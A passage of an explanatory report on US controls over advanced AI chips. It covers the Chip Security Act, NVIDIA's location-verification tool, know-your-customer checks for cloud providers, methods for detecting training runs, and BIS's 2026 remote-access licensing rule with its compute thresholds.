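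The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarizes its main provisions from a congressional press release:

- The Commerce Department must put location verification in place to keep advanced AI chips from reaching unauthorized places.
- Chipmakers must pass on credible information that their products may have reached restricted users.
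- The Commerce Department must study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorized transfer.

By December the reported requirement was somewhat looser. The reporter Maggie Eastland describes it as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. An operator might therefore comply by keeping a reliable count of its chips, without timing any signals. The new wording may be a fuller summary of the same idea rather than a concession to industry, because Eastland's sources said the bill had changed very little in the final negotiations, and CAIS Action Fund had already described on-site audits and inventories as acceptable.

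Allowing inventories would accommodate data centers that keep their chips offline, but the value of an operator's own count would depend on who audits it and how often. The Commerce Department would probably decide much of this when writing the detailed rules.

Fleet Intelligence combines an inventory with location data, so NVIDIA might be able to offer it as a ready-made way to comply. That would give the company a reason to get the tool into wide use before officials decide what counts as compliance. AMD and other chipmakers would still need their own mechanisms.

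| | NVIDIA's requirement | Chip Security Act, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | NVIDIA | The Commerce Department |
| Scope | Non-US neoclouds that use NVIDIA products | Advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| Accepted method | Fleet Intelligence | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| Duty to report suspected diversion | None announced | Chipmakers must tell the government |
| Status on December 4, 2026 | Announced, with no start date | Cleared for the defense bill, not yet law |

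The reporting duty could matter as much as the tracking. Chipmakers hear about suspicious customers from sales staff, repair requests and resellers, but without the duty, a company that wants to keep a customer has little reason to tell the government. But a chipmaker without access to its customers' location data would have less to report.

### How close is it to becoming law?

The bill's supporters chose to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for half a century, so a measure inside it is much more likely to pass than it would be alone. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) reported on November 11 that the Senate's version already included the Chip Security Act. It also included the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the Match Act, on chipmaking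 equipment. The House had passed a version with no comparable provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), so the two chambers had to negotiate.

House and Senate leaders agreed to attach all three. The last approval they needed was from Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export control legislation. Scott gave it on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. This account comes from people who spoke to Eastland anonymously about private talks and who expected the full package to appear within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it.

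A similar measure, the Gain AI Act, failed at this stage a year earlier, when a lobbying effort led by NVIDIA and backed by the White House got it removed from the previous defense bill. It would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before NVIDIA could sell them to China. In November 2026 the Trump administration was discussing the new bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. The Chip Security Act has since survived the negotiations in which the White House usually asks for its last changes, so it is less likely to be removed in the same way.

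It would still have good prospects if the defense bill stalled. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, is due to replace Scott as chair of the Banking Committee. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, has asked for "ironclad" legislation to keep AI technology from reaching China.

### The case for and against a legal duty

Supporters argue that export licenses mean little if nobody checks where the chips go. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cites the committee's finding that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used restricted NVIDIA chips. He also cites two recent sets of smuggling charges, one involving servers worth billions of dollars. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, renewed his call for the bill on the day NVIDIA reinstated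 Huang.

These cases are good evidence of large-scale smuggling but weaker evidence that location checks would have stopped it, since a smuggler can divert a chip before anyone switches it on. Companies that sell verification technology, such as Lucid Computing, stand to gain customers if the law requires it, so their assurances that the technology is ready need independent testing. The planned trial on 16 H100s in Europe would provide some of that testing.

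The industry's main objection, made by a group that includes NVIDIA, was that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. The doubt about feasibility is now weaker, because researchers have since located a rented B200 from timed replies and NVIDIA now promotes its own location software to Congress. "Untested" is still fair if it means untested against someone who is trying to cheat. The hosts cooperated in the B200 experiment and on the 100,000 GPUs now running NVIDIA's tool, so neither provides that kind of test.

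Cost is a smaller objection. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) notes that the bill could bring NVIDIA new compliance costs and reporting obligations. Estimates for a worldwide network of landmark servers reach only $12.5 million a year, so most of the expense would probably come from staff time, inspections and delayed sales.

NVIDIA's strongest public objections have been to hidden or remote control of its chips. In August 2025, it responded to suggestions that exported chips should have kill switches to disable them remotely. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," the company wrote, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that hackers could exploit such a backdoor too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded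 National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, it has also said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

NVIDIA can require Fleet Intelligence without contradicting either statement. Customers install the agent themselves, can read its source code and know that it reports to NVIDIA. None of the Chip Security Act's reported requirements involves switching chips off. But NVIDIA has given up the principle that customers decide whether to take part, which was one of its main assurances when it launched the tool.

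NVIDIA has not clearly said whether it now supports the bill. In its November 30 statement, the company backs legislation on the Commerce Department's new rule on remote access, but on smuggling it promises only to work with Congress and the administration. Senators also have reason to look at what NVIDIA does in private. At the December 3 hearing, Jim Banks, the Republican sponsor of the Gain AI Act, accused the company of spending $5 million to lobby against it. Huang had just told senators that the best chips should go to American companies first, and he said he didn't know the details of the act.

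NVIDIA has also had to reassure China. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator questioned the company about possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for sale in China. A US law requiring chipmakers to track their exports gives Chinese officials another argument for buying domestic chips. NVIDIA has less to lose from this than it once did, because it has stopped selling the H200 to China under license and tells investors to expect no revenue from the country. But less advanced products still brought in $2.4 billion there in the three months to October 2026.

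## What can know-your-customer checks reveal about who uses the chips?

Know-your-customer checks can establish which company is renting chips, who owns it and how much computing power it has paid for. Tracking a chip's location doesn't identify the people who use it over a network. A company that US rules bar from buying an H100 may still be able to rent one remotely, and officials depend on the cloud provider to identify that customer. The checks are weaker evidence of what the customer computes, and they can miss the real user if one company rents on behalf of another.

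A cloud provider that rents out chips can keep more control over them than an exporter that sells them. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* points out that export rules govern where a chip first goes but give no direct control over later resale. The provider can refuse customers from a particular country throughout a chip's life, as long as it knows who its users are.

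### The banking model

US law requires banks to look for signs of money laundering and terrorist financing among their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adapting these duties for companies that rent out AI chips.

| Duty | At a bank | At a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | Check who is opening the account | Check the company's registration, directors and tax number |
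| Find the beneficial owner | Name the people who own or control the customer | The same |
| Judge risk | Investigate riskier customers more thoroughly | Look for sanctions, unclear funding or ties to a country of concern |
| Keep watching | Look for unusual transactions | Look for chip use that doesn't fit the stated purpose |
| Keep records | Identity checks and transactions | Who received or was refused large amounts of computing power |
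| Report | Suspicious activity, to the Treasury | High-risk customers, to the Commerce Department |

A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company. The US definition that Egan and Heim cite includes anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. Identifying beneficial owners is essential for cloud providers because their largest customers are companies, and a company's registered name may not reveal who owns or controls it.

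Banking rules also show how such a scheme can fail. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, but customers became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress made a crime.

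### Who would be covered, and what would reach the government?

Egan and Heim's scheme would apply to providers with enough AI chips to train a leading model. It was aimed mainly at US cloud companies, but they suggested it could also cover companies that use their own chips. A provider would have to check any customer, American or foreign, whose total compute use passed a threshold. They suggested an initial threshold of roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which they expected would cover only a handful of models at the time. The government would lower the threshold if better algorithms made smaller training runs more dangerous, and could raise it if society became better at managing the risks.

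The threshold is measured in operations because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert hours into operations. A provider would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

The provider would keep most of the records and report a customer to the Commerce Department only if the customer matched a high-risk profile set by the government. One such customer would be a company on the Entity List, the department's list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions. Another would be a customer who asks for far more computing power than today's best models need.

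Egan and Heim preferred these checks to a ban on Chinese customers. They argued that a ban would reduce American companies' sales and encourage China to build its own supply, while a provider can stop renting to a customer at any time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that cloud access lets the US government see what Chinese technology companies are doing. Both arguments depend on the provider knowing which customers are Chinese. A customer that is cut off still keeps any model it has already trained.

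### From keeping records to cutting off access

Heim and colleagues developed the idea in 2024 by proposing four roles for cloud providers. As a securer, Larkspur would protect its customers' models from theft. As a record keeper, it would keep records of Dunmore Analytics' identity and chip-hours. As a verifier, it would compare Dunmore's declared purpose, weather modeling, with what the chips appeared to be doing. As an enforcer, it would limit or end Dunmore's access if Dunmore broke the rules.

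Record keeping and cutting off an account are the easiest of these, because providers already do both. Identity checks are probably feasible if they are rigorous enough. Security is harder. Heim and colleagues think good current practice would stop most opportunistic thieves but not hackers backed by a government. Providers can't block a particular model while allowing others, because they would need to see the customer's code or data.

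The researchers suggest that a provider first list the sets of chips it offers that can handle large-scale training, then check the identity of anyone who rents one and ask what it is for. Software would compare the answer with measurements from the cluster, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases. The provider would ask Dunmore about a mismatch before anyone reported it to a regulator.

### What the measurements show

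The simplest clue is what the customer orders. A customer who wants tens of thousands of AI chips joined by fast links is much more likely to be planning a large training run than one who wants the same number spread across several sites. The bill also lists the hours of use, which set an upper limit on the computing power available to the customer.

Network traffic helps show which chips are working together. If two nodes regularly exchange data, they are probably working on the same job, even if the provider can't tell what the job is. Traffic with the outside internet can also help show whether the chips are serving a model to users, because the model has to receive their questions and send back answers.

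Training and serving also tend to draw power in different patterns. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then use less power while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Serving has no such steady rhythm because users' requests arrive at irregular times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers in which serving left about 21% of the power capacity free for more machines, while training left only about 3% because the chips reached their peak power use together.

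Some customers rent whole machines and run all the software themselves, so the provider may not have measurements from inside those machines. It still controls the network and knows what it has billed.

### How well can a provider tell training from serving?

Recent experiments suggest that training is easy to tell apart from other work when nobody tries to hide it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that NVIDIA GPUs already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. The readings were taken once a second during 1,404 runs of training, serving and non-AI work. The software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

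The software also misclassified about 3% of the other work as training, which matters when real training runs are rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which ten are training runs. If the same error rates apply to whole jobs, the software will find nearly all ten but also flag about 30 other jobs, so about three out of four alarms will be false. Checking only customers with very large clusters would remove most of these false alarms, because few customers rent that many chips.

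The experiment used at most eight GPUs at a time, while a leading model needs tens of thousands. Training on several GPUs was easier to detect than training on one, partly because of the traffic between them, so larger clusters may be easier still. But accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs when the software had not seen that disguise before. Rahman and Tajdari also assume the readings are genuine. A cloud provider can be fairly confident of this when it controls the host computer, but a regulator can't assume it of readings from a company that runs its own chips.

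Measurements from outside the chip are harder to fake. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current going into a GPU ten million times a second. Their software distinguished between training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. However, cloud providers don't normally have the probe this requires on every GPU.

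A single power meter for the whole building would be much more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data. Its method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when the meter took at least two readings a second. Over a full day, it caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise in the study. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

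No one has yet confirmed these figures in a real data center. In the simulation, one job accounted for 90% of the AI computing power, so the method might do worse in a building shared by many customers of similar size. Kimpson and colleagues add that the meter detects a regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between the two kinds of work could also weaken as models do more computing while answering questions and as fine-tuning becomes more powerful. Some training methods already have a model produce large numbers of answers and then learn from them, so part of the training run looks like serving.

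### One bill on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. The bill shows 28.8 million chip-hours. With a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, the most the customer could have computed is:

**20,000 × 10¹⁵ × (5.2 × 10⁶) = 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP**

This is just over a threshold of 10²⁶. But at 40% of the peak, which is more realistic, the total is only about 4 × 10²⁵. The peak speed also assumes 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the same bill could cover any of these cases:

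| What the chips did for 60 days | Operations | Training run over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained one model with 16-bit numbers at full peak speed | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | Yes, but no real run is this efficient |
| Trained one model with 16-bit numbers at 40% of peak | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Trained one model with 8-bit numbers at 40% of peak | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Trained one model with 8-bit numbers at 50% of peak | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
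| Answered users' questions | Depends on demand | No |

The provider's choice of method determines when it acts. If it counts every chip at its 16-bit peak, the customer reaches the 50% warning on day 29, the 80% warning on day 47 and the threshold on day 58. If it measures 16-bit work at 40% of the peak, the customer never reaches the first warning. A cautious provider would use the 8-bit peak, because the 16-bit figure is not a true upper limit. The customer would then reach the threshold on day 29.

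An upper limit is a sensible trigger for an identity check, because checking a customer who turns out to be below the threshold does little harm. But it is poor evidence that the customer has trained a model above the threshold. Egan and Heim note that developers also experiment and refine their models, so their total compute may be two to four times that of the final training run. If the chips in this example ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the final run might have used only 1 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

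Providers could also set the hardware requirement too high. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s running at 34% of their peak. At the peak speed used here, that many chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶. A provider that looked only at customers with 60,000 chips or more would miss some runs above the threshold.

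Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing power than a leading model needs or far more. They also thought that large orders would usually go through a sales team, giving the provider a chance to ask what the chips were for before the customer used any of them.

### Resellers and shell companies

Larkspur may know who owns Dunmore and still not know who uses the chips. If Dunmore rents the chips to others, those customers won't appear in Larkspur's contract or on Dunmore's bill. Egan and Heim suggest that providers ask about subletting where relevant. A law could also require resellers to check their customers, but Larkspur would then depend on Dunmore to check them properly.

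A shell company, which exists mainly on paper, can also hide the user, because its registration may be genuine while its listed directors act for someone else. The 25% ownership test doesn't identify anyone if five people each own 20% of a company, so the provider has to work out who really controls it.

The usual remedy is to investigate more thoroughly when the risk is higher. Heim and colleagues cite the example of banks, which may pay for an intelligence report on a high-risk company and its owners. Egan and Heim add that government investigators could spot-check customers themselves, since few buy this much computing power. They still expect determined actors to find ways to hide. AI may make this easier, because websites already claim to generate convincing fake identity documents.

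Usage records can sometimes reveal what ownership papers don't. If Dunmore says it is a European weather company but most of its data goes to a country of concern, Larkspur has good reason to ask why. This check works best against careless customers, because a customer can disguise the address it connects from.

### Splitting the work among providers

A customer can also stay below the threshold by splitting its computing among several providers, much as people structure bank transactions to avoid reporting limits. If the customer in the example divided its 20,000 H100s equally among three providers, each provider would calculate a 16-bit upper limit of about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, too low to trigger the 50% warning.

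Heim and colleagues think the size of leading models makes this difficult. Each new generation has typically needed about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is just above what the current generation needs, the developer of a next-generation model would need more than ten providers to stay under it, and few companies have enough chips. But a model only slightly above the threshold could need just two providers, and newer chips make suitable providers easier to find because a smaller cluster is enough.

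Providers can catch some splitting by recording the rate of use as well as the total. Someone who rents 20,000 H100s for 20 days uses only a third as much as in the 60-day example, but at the same rate, which the provider could treat as a reason for a check. This doesn't help when the customer rents smaller clusters from different providers at once, because each provider then sees a lower rate too.

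Seferis and Fist (2026) propose in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers share reports on large jobs with one another or send them to a central body. The reports could identify customers by code instead of by name. The aim is to slow an evader down enough that its model is out of date when finished. A leading training run typically takes about 100 days, and they would consider the scheme a success if training while evading detection took three years or more.

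Their conclusion depends on the assumption that fewer than ten providers can train leading models, and that all of them check their customers and share the results. They acknowledge that such sharing is only partly in place. The codes would also have to refer to the beneficial owner, or a customer could use a different shell company with each provider and appear to be several unrelated customers.

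However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that providers will struggle to detect a training run split among them unless they share information, and that newer training methods make splitting easier because the sites need to communicate less often. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. It's unclear whether these methods would work for the largest models. Seferis and Fist note that some of the main experiments used only four servers with eight H100s each.

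Sharing customer information could also break US antitrust law, since the providers are competitors. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or a legal exemption, and point out that US authorities have already said companies may share information about cyber threats. A technique called private set intersection could also help by letting two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

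### Developers that own their chips

Know-your-customer checks reveal little when a company uses its own chips. For example, SpaceXAI can train models on its own chips at Colossus 2, and Google can use its own TPUs. The identity of the user is already known in these cases, so the remaining question is what the company is computing.

Heim and colleagues would make such companies keep the same records as a cloud provider, so that they couldn't avoid the rules by calling their work internal. But a company that checks itself has a reason to overlook problems. A provider with a large stake in its customer's success may have a similar incentive, as Amazon might with Anthropic. The researchers suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and a register of chip sales, which would help a regulator identify who has enough chips to be worth inspecting.

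An outside power meter might be most useful here, because the regulator wouldn't have to trust readings supplied by the company. Reporting requirements for developers, such as those in the EU's AI Act, provide some of the same information, but they also rely mainly on what the developer says.

### Privacy and cost

Cloud customers expect their provider not to look at their work, and many would object to regular reports about it. Supporters of the checks reply that billing records and power readings don't include code or training data. They also say data protection law is less of an obstacle because it mainly protects individuals, and these customers are large companies.

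This reply is only partly convincing. Egan and Heim suggest collecting information that includes the birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of a company's owners and key staff. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some measurements from inside a node could reveal details of a customer's data. They recommend clear limits on what providers collect and how they use it.

Foreign customers also have reason to worry that an American provider may have to give their data to the US government. In 2022 the government used a law on foreign surveillance to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. Europe's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. As a possible compromise, the provider could report a customer from a US ally to that ally's government, which would then share some of the information with the United States.

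Confidential computing could reduce the conflict in the long run. It keeps data in a protected part of the chip that the provider can't read, and could let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing anything else. Until such proofs are ready for everyday use, confidential computing mostly makes checking harder, because it hides the work from the provider.

The banking model is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They expect checks for AI chips to cost far less, because a high threshold would affect only a few customers of a few large providers. Those providers probably already check that customers can pay for such large orders.

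The argument about cost is strong for a scheme limited to the largest customers but doesn't apply to one that covers everyone. Heim and colleagues also concede that new duties could burden small providers more than large ones and strengthen the hyperscalers. Customers might also move to countries with looser rules. Egan and Heim propose countering this with common international standards, which the United States could support by threatening to withhold chips from countries that refuse to adopt them.

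### The US attempt to require customer checks

The US government first planned such checks in response to hackers who rented servers in the United States to carry out attacks. In a 2021 executive order, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to make infrastructure providers verify and record who was opening accounts. These providers rent out basic computing equipment and include cloud companies such as AWS. In 2023, Executive Order 14110 expanded the plan to include reports on foreign customers' largest training runs.

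The Commerce Department combined the two in a rule that it proposed in January 2024. Fist, in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, described it as one of the first big regulatory steps to follow from the AI order. According to Heim and colleagues, the proposal had three main parts:

- Providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer and look into its beneficial owners.
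- Providers would have to report large training runs by foreign customers.
- The government could order a provider to restrict an account, or all accounts in a particular country, if there was a pattern of malicious cyber activity.

This proposal was quite different from Egan and Heim's. A student in Brazil who rented one ordinary server would need an identity check, but an American start-up with 50,000 H100s would not. Executive Order 14110 relied on American developers to report their own large training runs. The proposal also gave the government no clear power to stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse it later.

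In 2023, before the department published its proposal, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president, criticized the idea of checking every foreign customer. Critics argued that these checks would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues did not defend this part of the plan. Egan and Heim had suggested a compromise, with light checks for ordinary customers and thorough ones for those above the compute threshold.

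President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reports on training runs, in January 2025. The identity checks also rested on his own 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect.

Congress was considering a different legal basis, the Remote Access Security Act, which the Carnegie Endowment described in May 2026. The bill would treat remote use of a controlled chip as an export. If it passed and BIS wrote rules under it, cloud providers would have to confirm that both the buyer and the actual user were free of restrictions or had a license.

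## What does the US remote-access rule require of data centers?

BIS introduced a remote-access rule on November 19, 2026, before Congress had passed the Remote Access Security Act. The rule requires a license when a data center outside the United States provides a large amount of AI computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 758 NVIDIA H100s. Companies that sell chips to a foreign data center now have to ask who its customers are and who owns those customers, and a sale may depend on the answers.

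### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

As the United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review (2026) suggests that smugglers probably took some of these chips to China, but had less reason to risk it when Chinese companies could rent the chips in those countries.

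A BIS rule of October 2023 had restricted chip exports to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. A Chinese company therefore couldn't buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia without a license. But the rule didn't mention Malaysian companies that bought the chips and rented them to Chinese ones. BIS had also advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new rule, quotes this advice and describes it as widely cited in the cloud industry.

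The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for chip exports worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and has now formally repealed it.

### When a data center needs a license

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the new requirements. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. The rule follows an executive order in calling AI "Super Intelligence".

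A company needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US measure of a chip's computing power. A company is restricted if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, are in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in the group, while several other summaries count 22.

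Under export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS reviews license applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions don't apply.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. Suppose Larkspur is a neocloud outside the United States with 4,000 H100s and no Chinese customers. A year after buying the chips, it rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The chips haven't moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, so Larkspur needs a license. It would need one even if it had bought the chips secondhand and had no part in importing them.

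BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing chips among them. The link can be digital as well as physical, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also applies if a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. If Dunmore Analytics had only European owners but rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Shanghai, Larkspur's ownership checks would find nothing wrong, but Larkspur would still need a license if it had reason to know about the arrangement.

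### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

The TPP of a chip comes from its manufacturer's figures:

**TPP = 2 × M × b**

M is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it uses. The formula has a 2 because a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. The total for a group of chips therefore doesn't depend on the number format the customer chooses, unlike an estimate in FLOP.

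Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. The number of H100s at the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center can therefore provide at most 757 H100s to restricted companies without exceeding the limit. National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
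| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low threshold for a modern data center. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, more than twice this threshold. Guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 MW. At 2.2 kW per GPU, roughly the figure for Colossus 2, the 360 GPUs in five GB200 racks would need less than 1 MW. Officials could not distinguish these racks from the others in the building using satellite images, so they have to rely on the provider's records.

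It's less clear whose chips to add together. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from Larkspur. Each has about 1.6 million TPP, and together they have 15.8 million. WilmerHale says the limit applies to the access that restricted companies receive at a site, which suggests adding all ten together. Katten writes of computing power for "a" restricted company and advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. A cautious operator would track both totals until BIS settles the question.

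### What could a customer train without a license?

The training compute formula shows what a customer could do with 757 H100s in 90 days, if the chips used 16-bit numbers and achieved 40% of their peak speed:

**C = 757 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) = 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

This is slightly less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer would need more than a year to reach the threshold, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers could halve these times.

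BIS wants to keep restricted companies from using foreign data centers to train or run advanced models. The limit makes it impractical to train one of today's largest models at a single site, but a company could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the same assumptions, 757 H100s could do that much computation in about 127 days. A company could also use the chips to adapt an existing model or answer users' questions.

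A customer could get more computing power by renting from several providers. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days would take about 3,250 H100s, which five unrelated providers could supply without any of them exceeding the limit. Training one model across all five sites might make them "linked data centers" under the rule, but the providers might not know about one another.

### The older limit of half a data center

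BIS also says the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China already covers some rentals. It considers chips to be for a Chinese company if that company bought them, directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than 50% of the data center's computing power. This test has no minimum size, so it can apply to a small data center that the new limit would not cover.

| H100s in the data center | Rented to one Chinese company | Over 12,000,000 TPP? | Over 50%? |
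|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 700 | No | No |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| 800 | 500 | No | Yes |
| 4,000 | 2,500 | Yes | Yes |

For the first test, an operator needs to know how many chips of each model it has rented to restricted companies. For the second, it also needs to know the data center's total capacity, which many cloud providers keep secret.

### Recommender systems and existing customers

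The new license requirement doesn't apply to a data center that provides computing power to restricted companies only for commercial recommender systems. These are tools that rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the software that chooses the next video in a social media app. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A Chinese online retailer could therefore rent thousands of H100s abroad to decide which products to show its customers, but not to write the product descriptions, because systems that generate new content don't qualify.

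The supplier must report each such arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it has made. It is hard to verify that the customer uses the chips only for recommendations. Recommenders also need training, so software that can distinguish training from other work would not reveal whether the customer was training a recommender or a chatbot.

Data centers that were already providing more than the limit have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The rule doesn't define "significant" computing power for these existing services, but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12,000,000 TPP limit.

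Katten found an inconsistency between these two provisions. The rule's introduction also says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license, which conflicts with the exemption. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries. For each application, BIS will consider US security and foreign policy, how well the country enforces its own export controls, and how closely it works with BIS. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list.

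An exclusion covers chips going to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. AWS could therefore receive chips for a Malaysian region without a license under this part of the rule, while a Malaysian neocloud could not. The exclusion does not affect the limit on remote access, which applies to AWS's foreign data centers too.

In return, the exporter must send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report must include:

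- the companies involved and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock code and export classification
- the TPP, quantity and transaction date

BIS could use these reports to keep a running count of the chips that American companies receive in each country. But the required details don't include serial numbers. If a company reported sending 500 H200s to Malaysia and an inspector later found 500 there, the inspector couldn't tell from the report whether they were the same chips.

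### Does the United Arab Emirates need a license too?

The law firm Holland & Knight describes a separate license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. The Emirates is not among the five countries in the rule's summary, which are the only ones most law firms mention.

This seems to conflict with the easing of US policy in July 2026. Ata (2026) reported in *Major US boost for UAE* that the country had received A:5 export status, which the United States gives to its most trusted partners. Hawkins (2026) described in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* a measure that would let the Emirati government obtain AI chips and other sensitive technology without a license. Both accounts could be right if the government and other approved buyers are exempt and everyone else in the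 country needs a license. A seller would need to check its buyer's status in the regulations before relying on this reading.

The remote-access limit clearly applies worldwide, so an Emirati data center needs a license to give a Chinese company remote access to 1,000 H100s, regardless of how the data center obtained the chips.

### The seller must know its customer's customers

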